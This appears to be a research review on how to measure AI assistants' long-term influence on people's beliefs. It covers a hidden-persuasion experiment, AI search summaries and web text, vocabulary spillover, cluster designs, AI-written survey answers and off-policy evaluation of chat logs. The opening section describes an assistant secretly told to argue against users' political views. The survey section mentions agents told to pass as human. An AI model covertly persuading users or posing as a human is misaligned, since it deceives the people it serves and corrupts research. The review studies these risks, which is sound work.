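Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated persuasion in something closer to ordinary use. They built their own assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks in which people got used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight:

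- In the stealth group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's position on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This is a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- The control group used the same assistant without those instructions.
- The third group also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

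The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (confidence interval 0 to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also measured the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month. The hidden persuasion changed that share by an estimated 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

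The control group suits this question unusually well. Participants could presumably also use ChatGPT or Gemini, but that hardly matters here because those assistants had no instructions to argue against each person's view of basic income. Such use would ruin a comparison with people who use no AI. The groups also used the same interface and received the same payments for using it. When too few conversations touched on basic income, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, which kept the groups comparable. By contrast, Meta's emergency changes during the 2020 election experiment may have affected mainly one group.

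The stealth group had too little exposure to the assistant's arguments. Even after the changes, only 60% of the group ever had a conversation in which basic income came up. Over eight weeks, participants averaged 3.0 such conversations if the assistant argued for the policy and 1.8 if it argued against it. Adjusting for participants who never had one raises the estimate to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

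Velez and colleagues found no sign that the influence built up from week to week. They also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many chances each person would give the assistant to bring up the subject. The third of people with the most predicted chances had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but didn't change their minds more. This is weak evidence against a cumulative effect, because the two groups averaged only 1.9 and 0.8 persuasive conversations. People who raise a subject every day with an assistant that has a slant on it could have hundreds of such conversations.

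The experiment is good evidence that a restrained hidden instruction on one political issue has little effect over two months. It can't estimate the total influence of using an assistant, because the control group also used one for 12 weeks. Many participants had also given the new assistant a profile of their preferences written by the AI they used before.

A two-year, unpaid version might also lose the people who noticed the slant, and those who remained would no longer be comparable with the controls. The stealth group was more likely than the controls to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it significantly less during the eight weeks, but they were being paid.

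### Using a standard instead of an untouched group

Some researchers study an assistant's influence without a control group. For its 2026 study of disempowerment patterns, Anthropic used an AI model to classify real conversations with Claude and find those in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing a message to a partner that the user then sends unchanged. This method can count such conversations and show which subjects they concern, but it can't show what the users would have done without Claude. Someone who sends a harsh message written by Claude might otherwise have written a harsher one or sent nothing.

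*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts with competing views. Organisers survey the participants before and after. Hewitt and colleagues treat the resulting changes of opinion as an example of legitimate influence, then ask whether a chatbot moves people in the same direction.

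In one study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Three quarters of them discussed policy proposals, 65 in all, that earlier deliberative polls had covered. The other quarter, the control group, talked about travel. Across the proposals, the average changes in people's answers after a policy discussion were positively associated with the changes in the earlier polls. The control group's changes were not, so the resemblance probably came from discussing the policies rather than from using a chatbot or answering the questions twice.

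After the policy conversations, opinions were more spread out than before, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas the deliberative polls had brought people closer together. The increase was statistically significant when Hewitt and colleagues compared opinions before and after the conversations, but not when they compared the change with that in the control group (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore leaves open whether chatbots polarise people.

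The six models, all from different companies, had very similar effects on opinion, with no significant differences overall. A company that used a rival's customers as its control group could therefore miss most of its own assistant's influence.

Agreement with the polls is also a limited test of whether a chatbot's influence is legitimate. A chatbot could move people in the same direction by flattering them or leaving out the best counterarguments, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar results don't imply similar mechanisms.

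Three of the four polls took place in 2019, 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone had used an assistant like ChatGPT. Their participants are among the few people in this research whose opinions assistants had almost certainly not influenced. But the benchmark uses only how much those people's opinions changed during a deliberation, so it is a standard for one conversation. To estimate years of influence, a researcher would have to compare what people believed before the polls with what similar people believe now, and much besides AI has changed since 2019. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other subjects, because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll.

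## How does AI influence reach people who do not use it?

People who never use an AI assistant still read web pages that assistants wrote, see AI summaries above their search results, and talk to friends, colleagues and doctors who use assistants. So even if a company ran a two-year holdout in which nobody in the control group used any assistant, including a rival's, AI might still change the group's views.

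### Summaries in search results

AI search summaries are the easiest of these exposures to count. At least 11% of American adults read them but don't use chatbots. Among people aged 65 and over, the share is at least 15%, because 38% read the summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, and only 23% use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Only 30% of all adults say they don't read the summaries, and another 10% aren't sure.

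People may read only the AI summary for some searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 Americans for a month in early 2025, when about 18% of their Google searches produced a summary. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of the gap may be because Google tends to summarise answers to simple questions, which need fewer clicks anyway.

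A summary can also change opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and the control group's page had none. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes toward the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also reduced support for related policies by 0.23 standard deviations, but summaries of benefits had no significant effect on it. The researchers measured these changes in a single session. More balanced summaries would probably have less effect than these one-sided ones, though people may see several a day.

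A website can withhold its own AI summaries from a control group, as The Washington Post did in 2024 before launching AI answers in its site search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses that experiment, in which 26,639 readers saw ordinary results and 10,922 saw an AI answer above them. But the newspaper could control only its own search page, so the control group could still read Google's summaries.

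### Web pages that AI wrote

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran AI-detection software on the pages and corrected for its errors, partly by checking how often it flagged pages from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

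*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, but found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues flagged over a third. Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from Visokay and colleagues' correction for AI text that detectors miss, and from differences in what counts as AI text. Language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

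How much AI text people read online depends on which sites they visit. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the web's most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central ones. This suggests that people who mostly visit well-known sites encounter less AI text than the average across pages implies. Searching can lead people to more of it. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) entered the titles of 2,000 how-to articles into Bing and could assess 10,232 of the sites that came up. About 10% were mostly AI-written, compared with about 4% of sites in a random sample.

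None of these figures measures influence, because a roofer's website may give the same advice whether the roofer or an assistant wrote it. To find an effect on readers, researchers need some trait that AI text has and human writing mostly lacks.

### AI-favoured words in speech

Vocabulary offers one way to trace AI influence, because early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "meticulous". *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looked for these words in podcasts, and the researchers later extended their data to April 2026. They used software to select 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation, so that few speakers would be reading out text that ChatGPT had written.

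The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same course as "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than this estimate, with a confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The rise was 31% in business podcasts and 9% in a sample from all categories, while the share fell slightly in sports podcasts.

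Use of "delve" then fell, and by the last six months of the data it was 15% below its predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then the word was well known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than predicted.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

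The experiment is strong evidence that users pick up an assistant's words, at least for a few minutes. The podcasts suggest that many people then heard those words from other people. But nobody knows which podcast speakers used ChatGPT, so the data can't show that non-users adopted the words too. Yakura and colleagues built the synthetic control from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, but they acknowledge that ChatGPT may have affected those words too, which would contaminate the control.

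Other studies had similar results. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compared the use of 34 AI-associated words before and after 2022 in 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the result as the same convergence. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of AI had become more frequent in talks at machine-learning conferences. This evidence is weaker because speakers may have used AI to prepare their talks.

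### From patients to their doctors

A hospital experiment provides better evidence that AI influence passes from users to other people, and it concerns decisions rather than vocabulary. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They offered a random group of patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached warnings to mentions of medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

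Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%. The chatbot therefore affected what doctors did, although the researchers gave it only to patients. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the influence then reached other patients. Before assigning patients, they had randomly divided the doctors into two groups. They gave chatbot access to half of the patients who booked with the first group and to none of those who booked with the second. If the first group of doctors had changed their habits, their patients without access should have received different treatment from the second group's patients, but the researchers detected no difference.

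But only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it, so about one in 12 of the first group's patients had consulted it. The experiment also lasted just a month. Doctors might well change their habits if, for years, most of their patients arrived with advice from an assistant.

Less is known about how AI influence spreads through ordinary conversation. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that talking to a chatbot with opinions changed people's opinions and how they later communicated with others. This does not show whether those others changed their minds.

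### Direct, spillover and total effects

Writing a person's two possible answers as Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that their answer doesn't depend on whether other people use an assistant. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference". If the assumption fails, each person has many possible answers, depending on who else uses an assistant.

In 2008 Hudgens and Halloran defined a set of effects for this situation, which Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, apply to vaccines. Vaccines have the same complication, because they can also protect unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of a disease. For assistants, let Y(1; s) be the average answer people would give if they used one and a share s of their town did too. Let Y(0; s) be the average if they didn't use one but the same share of the town did. Then:

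direct effect = Y(1; s) − Y(0; s)

spillover effect = Y(0; s) − Y(0; 0)

total effect = Y(1; s) − Y(0; 0) = direct effect + spillover effect

Suppose people would average 50 on an opinion question if assistants didn't exist. In a town where 60% of people use one, living among users raises everyone's score by 3 points, and using an assistant raises users' scores by another 2. Non-users then average 53 and users 55. A perfectly enforced holdout would measure a difference of 2 points, but the total effect on users is 5. The town's average rises by 4.2 points, which Hudgens and Halloran call the overall effect.

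Dividing by the uptake difference wouldn't recover the missing 3 points, because in a perfect holdout that difference is already 1.

Spillover can work in the opposite direction from the direct effect, so the holdout does not necessarily give a minimum for the total effect. Publicity about "delve" may have put people off the word even if they had never used ChatGPT. If spillover in the example were −3 instead of 3, the total effect would be −1, but the holdout would still show a rise of 2. Jia and colleagues similarly found in simulated epidemics that a vaccine's direct impact was no longer a reliable lower bound on its overall impact when the disease became more transmissible over time.

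### Randomising schools, towns or regions

To measure spillover, researchers need to compare people who live among many users with people who live among few. One way is to randomise whole clusters, such as schools, towns or regions, so that everyone in a cluster gets the assistant or nobody does. The difference between the averages of the two sets of clusters then includes any spillover within them.

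A randomised saturation design also varies the share of people treated in each cluster. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai and Pouget-Abadie, 2022) defines it as a design that randomly assigns each cluster a proportion to treat. Researchers then choose the individuals at random within each cluster. The hospital experiment used this design, with each doctor's patients as a cluster and proportions of zero and one half. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) cites applications including deworming and job placement.

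If spillover in the earlier example grows in proportion to the share of users, a saturation design would produce these averages:

| Share of the town using an assistant | Non-users | Users | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | – | 50 |
| 30% | 51.5 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
| 60% | 53 | 55 | 54.2 |

Comparing users with non-users in the same town gives the direct effect, which is 2 points. Comparing non-users in different towns gives the spillover, which is 1.5 points where 30% of people use the assistant and 3 points where 60% do.

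Researchers who can't randomise clusters sometimes exclude controls with close ties to users. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) did this when estimating how much AI raised academics' productivity. The estimated gain for 2025 was 81% under one rule for excluding comparison authors linked to AI users through co-authors, and 88% under a stricter rule. According to the paper, this check does not bound the size of the spillover. An academic whose co-authors all avoid AI can still read papers that AI helped to write.

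### What clustering costs

Because people in the same town tend to give similar answers, randomising towns multiplies the required sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people surveyed per cluster, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between clusters. If researchers survey 200 people per town and ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. Those 200 people provide about as much information as 40 people chosen independently.

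The table applies this to three differences, again with an 80% chance of detection. The smallest is the effect Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The others are the direct and overall effects in the example, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Difference to detect | People per group, randomising individuals | People per group, randomising towns | Towns per group |
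|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 standard deviations | 13,600 | 67,500 | 338 |
| 0.10 (2 points) | 1,570 | 7,800 | 39 |
| 0.21 (4.2 points) | 360 | 1,770 | 9 |

Surveying more people in each town soon stops helping, because the number of towns needed per group can't fall below ρ times the number of people needed when randomising individuals. For the smallest difference, that minimum is about 271 towns per group.

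Clustering requires fewer extra people if spillover is large. In the example, a holdout needs about 1,570 people per group to detect the direct effect of 2 points. Randomising towns takes about 1,770 per group to detect the overall effect of 4.2 points, which is closer to what the company wants to know. The company would actually need somewhat more, because the formula underestimates the sample needed with so few towns. It would also have to keep one set of towns free of assistants.

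### Few clusters are really separate

Cluster and saturation designs usually assume partial interference, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* defines as interference within groups but not between them. This can be reasonable for an infection that spreads through physical contact, if the groups are villages that rarely mix. It is much less reasonable for an assistant used around the world, because people in a town without assistants still read the same websites and listen to the same podcasts as everyone else.

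Suppose that only 1 of the 3 points of spillover comes from neighbours and colleagues, and the other 2 come from the web and national media. The web and national media reach every town, including the controls, so those 2 points cancel out. Users in the treated towns would differ from people in the assistant-free towns by 3 points, not 5, and that difference would include only the local part of the spillover.

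Less influence spreads between larger clusters, but there are fewer of them. Schools in the same city share teachers, friends and local news. Regions share national media. Countries with different languages are more separate, and a ban or staggered release may keep an assistant out of some of them, but there are too few countries to average out their other differences. Jia and colleagues note that measuring an overall impact takes at least two groups that don't interact, and that trials that randomise both groups and individuals are rare because they are expensive and hard to justify.

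A few companies also supply most of the assistants, so the same model can influence people in towns that have no contact with each other. To illustrate this, Yakura and colleagues simulated a social network in which a single source with many connections spread its preferred word much further than a randomly placed speaker did, even to people with no direct link to it.

### When AI answers the survey

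AI can also contaminate the measurements. If participants paste survey questions into an assistant and submit its answers, researchers measure the assistant's output instead of the participants' opinions. This can create a false difference between the groups if one does it more than the other. Suppose both groups' own answers would average 50, and AI-written answers average 60. If 20% of the treatment group and 5% of the controls submit AI-written answers, the groups will average 52 and 50.5, and the assistant will seem to have moved opinions by 1.5 points.

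The problem varies widely between sources of participants. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 on two websites that pay people for such tasks. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, and anyone who pasted at least once for every open-ended question. They flagged 8% of 50 respondents on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not verify who had used AI, so some of the flagged people may have written their own answers.

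The flagged respondents also answered multiple-choice questions differently. For example, they were more comfortable with drones recording them in private places such as bedrooms. Either AI had chosen those answers or careless respondents had clicked at random, and either would distort a study of opinions.

Xu and Malkin tested several countermeasures:

- Asking people not to use AI may help. On Prolific, the researchers detected no AI use among the 50 people they asked, compared with four of the 50 they didn't, but a gap that small could be chance.
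- Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use to about 27.5%, but 29.4% of respondents gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.
- Asking people whether they had used AI missed every suspected case on Prolific.
- A comprehension question still caught some inattentive people. Only 67% of flagged respondents answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others.

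Response speed is a poor way to detect AI use. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) suggests looking for unusually fast answers to demanding questions, which might catch a fully automated respondent. But people who paste answers by hand lose time switching between windows. Xu and Malkin's flagged respondents took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasting, giving clear instructions, and asking respondents directly about AI use.

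These checks may not work for long against browser agents, which can fill in a whole survey without copying. When Xu and Malkin tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, they often disclosed that they were AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. Researchers can't count on every agent to do this, especially one whose owner has told it to pass as human. Interviewing people by phone or in person would make cheating harder, but each answer would cost more, and a study of spillover may need tens of thousands of answers.

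## Can conversation logs replace a control group?

An AI company may struggle to find people without an assistant, but it has records of millions of conversations with its own assistant. Off-policy evaluation uses records of one system's behaviour to estimate what would have happened under another. A policy here is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response in a given situation. If the method worked for beliefs, a company could learn how a less agreeable assistant would have affected its users without having to deploy one.

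### Reweighting the conversations

The usual set-up, as in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016), has a context x, a response a and an outcome r. For an assistant, x is everything the model had in front of it when it replied, a is the reply, and r is whatever the company measures afterwards. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that the logged system gives reply a in context x, and π′(a|x) the probability that the new system does. Each logged reply gets an importance weight:

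w = π′(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

The inverse-propensity estimate of the average outcome under the new system is then

V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢrᵢ

where n is the number of logged replies. Replies that the new system would give more often count for more, and replies it would give less often count for less.

Suppose users state a political opinion, and the assistant either agrees or raises an objection. The current version agrees 80% of the time, and a planned version would agree 40% of the time. After each conversation, users rate their confidence in the opinion from 0 to 100.

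| Reply | Logged conversations | Average confidence afterwards | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 800 | 70 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |
| Objects | 200 | 60 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 |

The plain average in the logs is 68. The weighted average is (800 × 0.5 × 70 + 200 × 3 × 60) / 1,000 = 64, so the planned version would leave people about four points less confident.

This works because assistants choose their words partly at random, so two people in the same context can get different replies. But x has to include everything else that affected the choice. If the assistant objects mainly to people who already sound unsure, and the analysts leave how unsure people sound out of x, the 60 partly reflects who received objections.

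Weighting also costs precision. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. Because the weights average 1, dividing the 1,000 conversations by the average squared weight of 2 gives the same answer. If the old version had objected only 2% of the time, each objection would have a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would be about 55.

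If the old version had never objected, the logs would contain no information about objections. Off-policy evaluation therefore needs overlap, meaning the old version must have had some chance of giving every reply the new one might give.

### Predicting the outcome instead

In the direct method, analysts train a model on the logs to predict the outcome from the context and the reply, then average its predictions over the replies that the new system would give. This is usually more precise than weighting, but any error in the predictions carries over into the estimate. Suppose the model correctly predicts a confidence of 70 after agreement but predicts 66 after an objection, when the true value is 60. The direct estimate is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 66 = 67.6, and the company would conclude that the planned version has almost no effect on confidence.

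A doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and adds the weighted average of the prediction errors in the logs. In the example, the predictions are wrong only for objections, which make up 20% of the logs and have a weight of 3. The correction is 0.2 × 3 × (60 − 66) = −3.6, which brings the estimate back to 64. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied the technique to this problem and explains that the estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities or the predictions are accurate.

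In practice both are usually a little wrong, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) analyses this case. Suppose the company also believes that the old version objected 25% of the time, when the true rate was 20%. Weighting alone would give 58.7, the direct method still gives 67.6, and the doubly robust estimate is 64.7, by far the closest to 64.

### Why long conversations defeat weighting

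The example has one reply per conversation. The weight of a longer conversation is the product of its replies' weights, and *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) explains that the variance also grows multiplicatively. If the mean squared weight is 1.1 per turn and the turns are independent, the mean squared weight of a conversation with n turns is 1.1ⁿ.

| Turns | Mean squared weight | What a million conversations are worth |
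|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 909,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 386,000 |
| 50 | 117 | 8,500 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 73 |
| 150 | 1.6 million | less than one |

A mean squared weight of 1.1 corresponds to a modest change. In the two-style example, the new version would agree about 67% of the time instead of 80%.

Measuring cumulative influence requires weighting a person's whole history with the assistant, which is far longer than 100 turns. Someone who sends ten messages a day for two years sends 7,300. If the mean squared weight grew by a factor of 1.1 per turn, it would have more than 300 digits by the end of that history. To keep the effective sample from shrinking more than tenfold, the new version could agree at most about 0.7 percentage points less often than the old one, and few companies would need to evaluate so small a change.

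*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* proposed avoiding this by weighting the situations a system gets into instead of the whole path that led there. However, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) showed that over a finite number of steps, neither this method nor another popular alternative is guaranteed to reduce the variance. Weighting situations also works best when they recur, and the context of a long conversation almost never repeats because it includes everything said so far.

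### A test on 4,961 prompts

Even a single reply can be too long for weighting, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. They started with 5,000 English prompts and kept the 4,961 with complete data.

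Five systems answered every prompt. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, served as the logged system. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the conversation), the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version designed to be confusing and unhelpful. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the quality of every answer, and Landesberg and Narayan treated those scores as the truth. A much cheaper model also scored every answer, and they corrected its scores using a sample of the GPT-5 scores. They then checked how often each method ranked a pair of systems correctly.

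| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Weighting the logged answers | 38% |
| Weighting, with stabilised weights | 47% |
| Doubly robust, with stabilised weights | 94% |
| Direct: new answers, corrected cheap scores | 94% |
| Direct: new answers, uncorrected cheap scores | 91% |

Guessing would get 50%. For the three systems that really differed from the logged one, the effective sample size was below 1% of the number of prompts. Landesberg and Narayan stabilised the weights, mainly by making them less uneven, which raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%. They had expected this to make the method work, but the ranking was still no better than chance.

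A large effective sample size shows only that no handful of conversations dominates the result. An analyst could get an effective sample size of 100% by setting every weight to 1, but the result would be the old system's average. The estimate's reliability also depends on whether the logs contain the kind of answer the new system gives. To check this, Landesberg and Narayan defined a region of typical answers that contains 90% of what the new system writes, and measured the share of logged answers that fell inside it. The share was between 19% and 49% for the three systems, and they recommend at least 70% before anyone relies on weights.

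Poor coverage is probably not the whole explanation. By Landesberg and Narayan's formula, shares of that size would alone inflate the standard error by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1, but they put the total inflation at 24 to 61. Most of the inflation presumably comes from the two systems favouring different typical answers. The probabilities were also unreliable. The clone should have had an effective sample size of nearly 100%, but its raw figure was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't separate this problem from the lack of coverage. A company that runs its own models might do somewhat better, because it could probably calculate the probabilities more accurately than researchers who rely on a hosting service.

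The direct method did well because it didn't need the old answers. Anyone with access to a new model can run that model on the old prompts and score its answers. But each score was GPT-5's rating of a single answer, and a company interested in influence needs to know what the user believed weeks later. A model could only predict that from the text, as surrogate indices predict a late outcome from early measures.

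Such predictions can fail for the systems that most need checking. The correction that Landesberg and Narayan learned from the logged system's answers worked for the clone, the new prompt and the larger model. For the unhelpful system, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on an honest assistant's conversations to predict how much users change their minds might likewise be badly wrong about a manipulative assistant. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new system against 50 to 200 reference scores. For beliefs, that would mean surveying people who had used the new system, so the company would be running an experiment again.

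### How much the logs add to an experiment

Logs are harder to interpret when users choose the model themselves. A programmer may pick a stronger model for harder problems, which would make that model look worse than it is. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) examines how to combine three kinds of data: a large log of conversations in which users chose their model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and replays of old prompts through each model. It proves that the experiment and the replays together are enough to estimate how well each model would do, and that the log can only make that estimate more precise.

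In one of Jin and Syrgkanis's tests, each method recommended the best of 20 models for summarising each news article, using quality scores from an AI judge. With 20 outcomes from a randomised experiment, adding 2,000 logged outcomes reduced the average loss from wrong recommendations from 0.017 to 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 randomised outcomes, the experiment alone did about as well as any method that used the log, even when the log had 20,000 entries. Both the log and the experiment were built by resampling a fixed set of summaries, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real users. Still, a company that can randomise a few hundred people may gain little from adding a much larger log.

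Their proof covers only single exchanges with a model that keeps no memory of the user. In a longer conversation, the user's hidden traits affect what the user says next, and therefore what the model writes. Replaying old prompts without a user's stored memories may also produce answers that the user would never have seen. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) found that the same model can give quite different answers to the same question in different users' sessions and with no user history.

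### A health coach with seven users

Evaluating a few broad choices instead of exact wording can keep the weights manageable. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) built a chatbot that coached people using data from their wearable devices. Seven students used it over several days and rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars. For each reply, Ozolcer and Bae considered only whether the chatbot had used a tool, such as web search, and whether the style was concise or detailed. They capped the weights at 50, and at most 0.29% of the weights reached the cap.

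Always using a tool would have scored an estimated 0.30 on a combined measure of satisfaction, tool success and engagement, compared with 0.04 for never using one. The confidence intervals overlapped, at 0.00 to 0.52 and −0.05 to 0.20. The result also depends on how the parts were combined. When satisfaction was estimated separately from the other two, always using a tool scored slightly worse on both estimates. It scored higher only on the combined measure, which weighted the parts differently for people with high and low health literacy.

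The average also hid differences between users. For people with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, constant tool use would have lowered satisfaction by an estimated 1.4 standard deviations. The seven students were divided into four types, so this estimate may describe only one or two people. It reasonably illustrates how an average can mislead, but it provides little evidence about health coaching.

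The chatbot hadn't recorded the probabilities of its choices, so Ozolcer and Bae had to reconstruct them with a statistical model. They evaluated each turn separately and said they were not claiming to estimate the long-term value of a policy. Turn-by-turn evaluation avoids multiplying weights, but it takes the conversation up to each turn as given, so it can't show where the conversation would have gone if the chatbot had behaved differently from the start.

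### Two methods that avoid weights

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaces weighting with simulation. Its method, ADWM, learns from logs how an environment responds to an AI agent's actions. A new agent then acts in the simulated environment one step at a time, and ADWM adds up the agent's predicted rewards. The researchers tested it on four sets of tasks, including online shopping and household chores in a text game. Over whole tasks, the ratios between the new and old agents' action probabilities spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, which makes ordinary weighting unworkable.

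ADWM's rankings of agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with the agents' real performance, compared with −0.61 for basic importance weighting. But most of these rankings involved only five versions of one agent, which differed in how often they acted at random, from never to always. Ranking such versions is easier than comparing two good assistants. With so few versions, the correlations were also very uncertain, and one had a confidence interval from −0.91 to 1.

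The method assumes that the simulator predicts reactions to the new agent as well as it predicts reactions to the old one. This is plausible for a shopping site, which responds to a click much the same way no matter who makes it. An AI company would need to simulate its users, including how their beliefs change over months, and it would already have to know a lot about cumulative influence to build that simulator.

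*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses matching. It converts each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Several small AI models predict how people would judge the new system's replies. The method then corrects these predictions using human judgements of the old system's replies, giving the most weight to old replies that resemble the new ones. It doesn't require knowing the probability of a text.

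Xiang and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of other models. With one way of combining the small models, the average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a doubly robust estimator and 41.4 for weighting alone. The improvement was less certain on a second dataset, where the average error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10.3 points instead of 12.5 but varied a lot between repetitions.

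Matching also needs overlap, but only in meaning, not exact wording. It assumes that the predictions are wrong by similar amounts for similar texts. That assumption may hold for overall quality, but it is riskier for persuasion. Two answers about a vaccine could be almost identical except that one leaves out a rare side effect, and readers might form different beliefs as a result. Xiang and colleagues tested only single replies and left longer conversations to future work.

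### What no estimator can recover

Better statistics could improve all of these methods, but they can't supply information missing from the logs. The most important gap is data on people without an assistant. Every logged reply came from an assistant, so the probability of "no assistant" under the old system is zero, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. A direct method would produce an estimate, but nobody could use the logs to check whether it was right.

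Days on which a user sent no messages don't fill this gap. The user chose those days, perhaps because of a holiday or an illness, and still held any beliefs formed in earlier conversations. Replies in which the assistant declines to help don't fill it either, because the user has still consulted an assistant and may turn to another one.

Logs can therefore at best compare one version with another. In the earlier example, the older version moved opinions by six points and the current one by seven, so even perfect off-policy evaluation would recover only the one-point difference.

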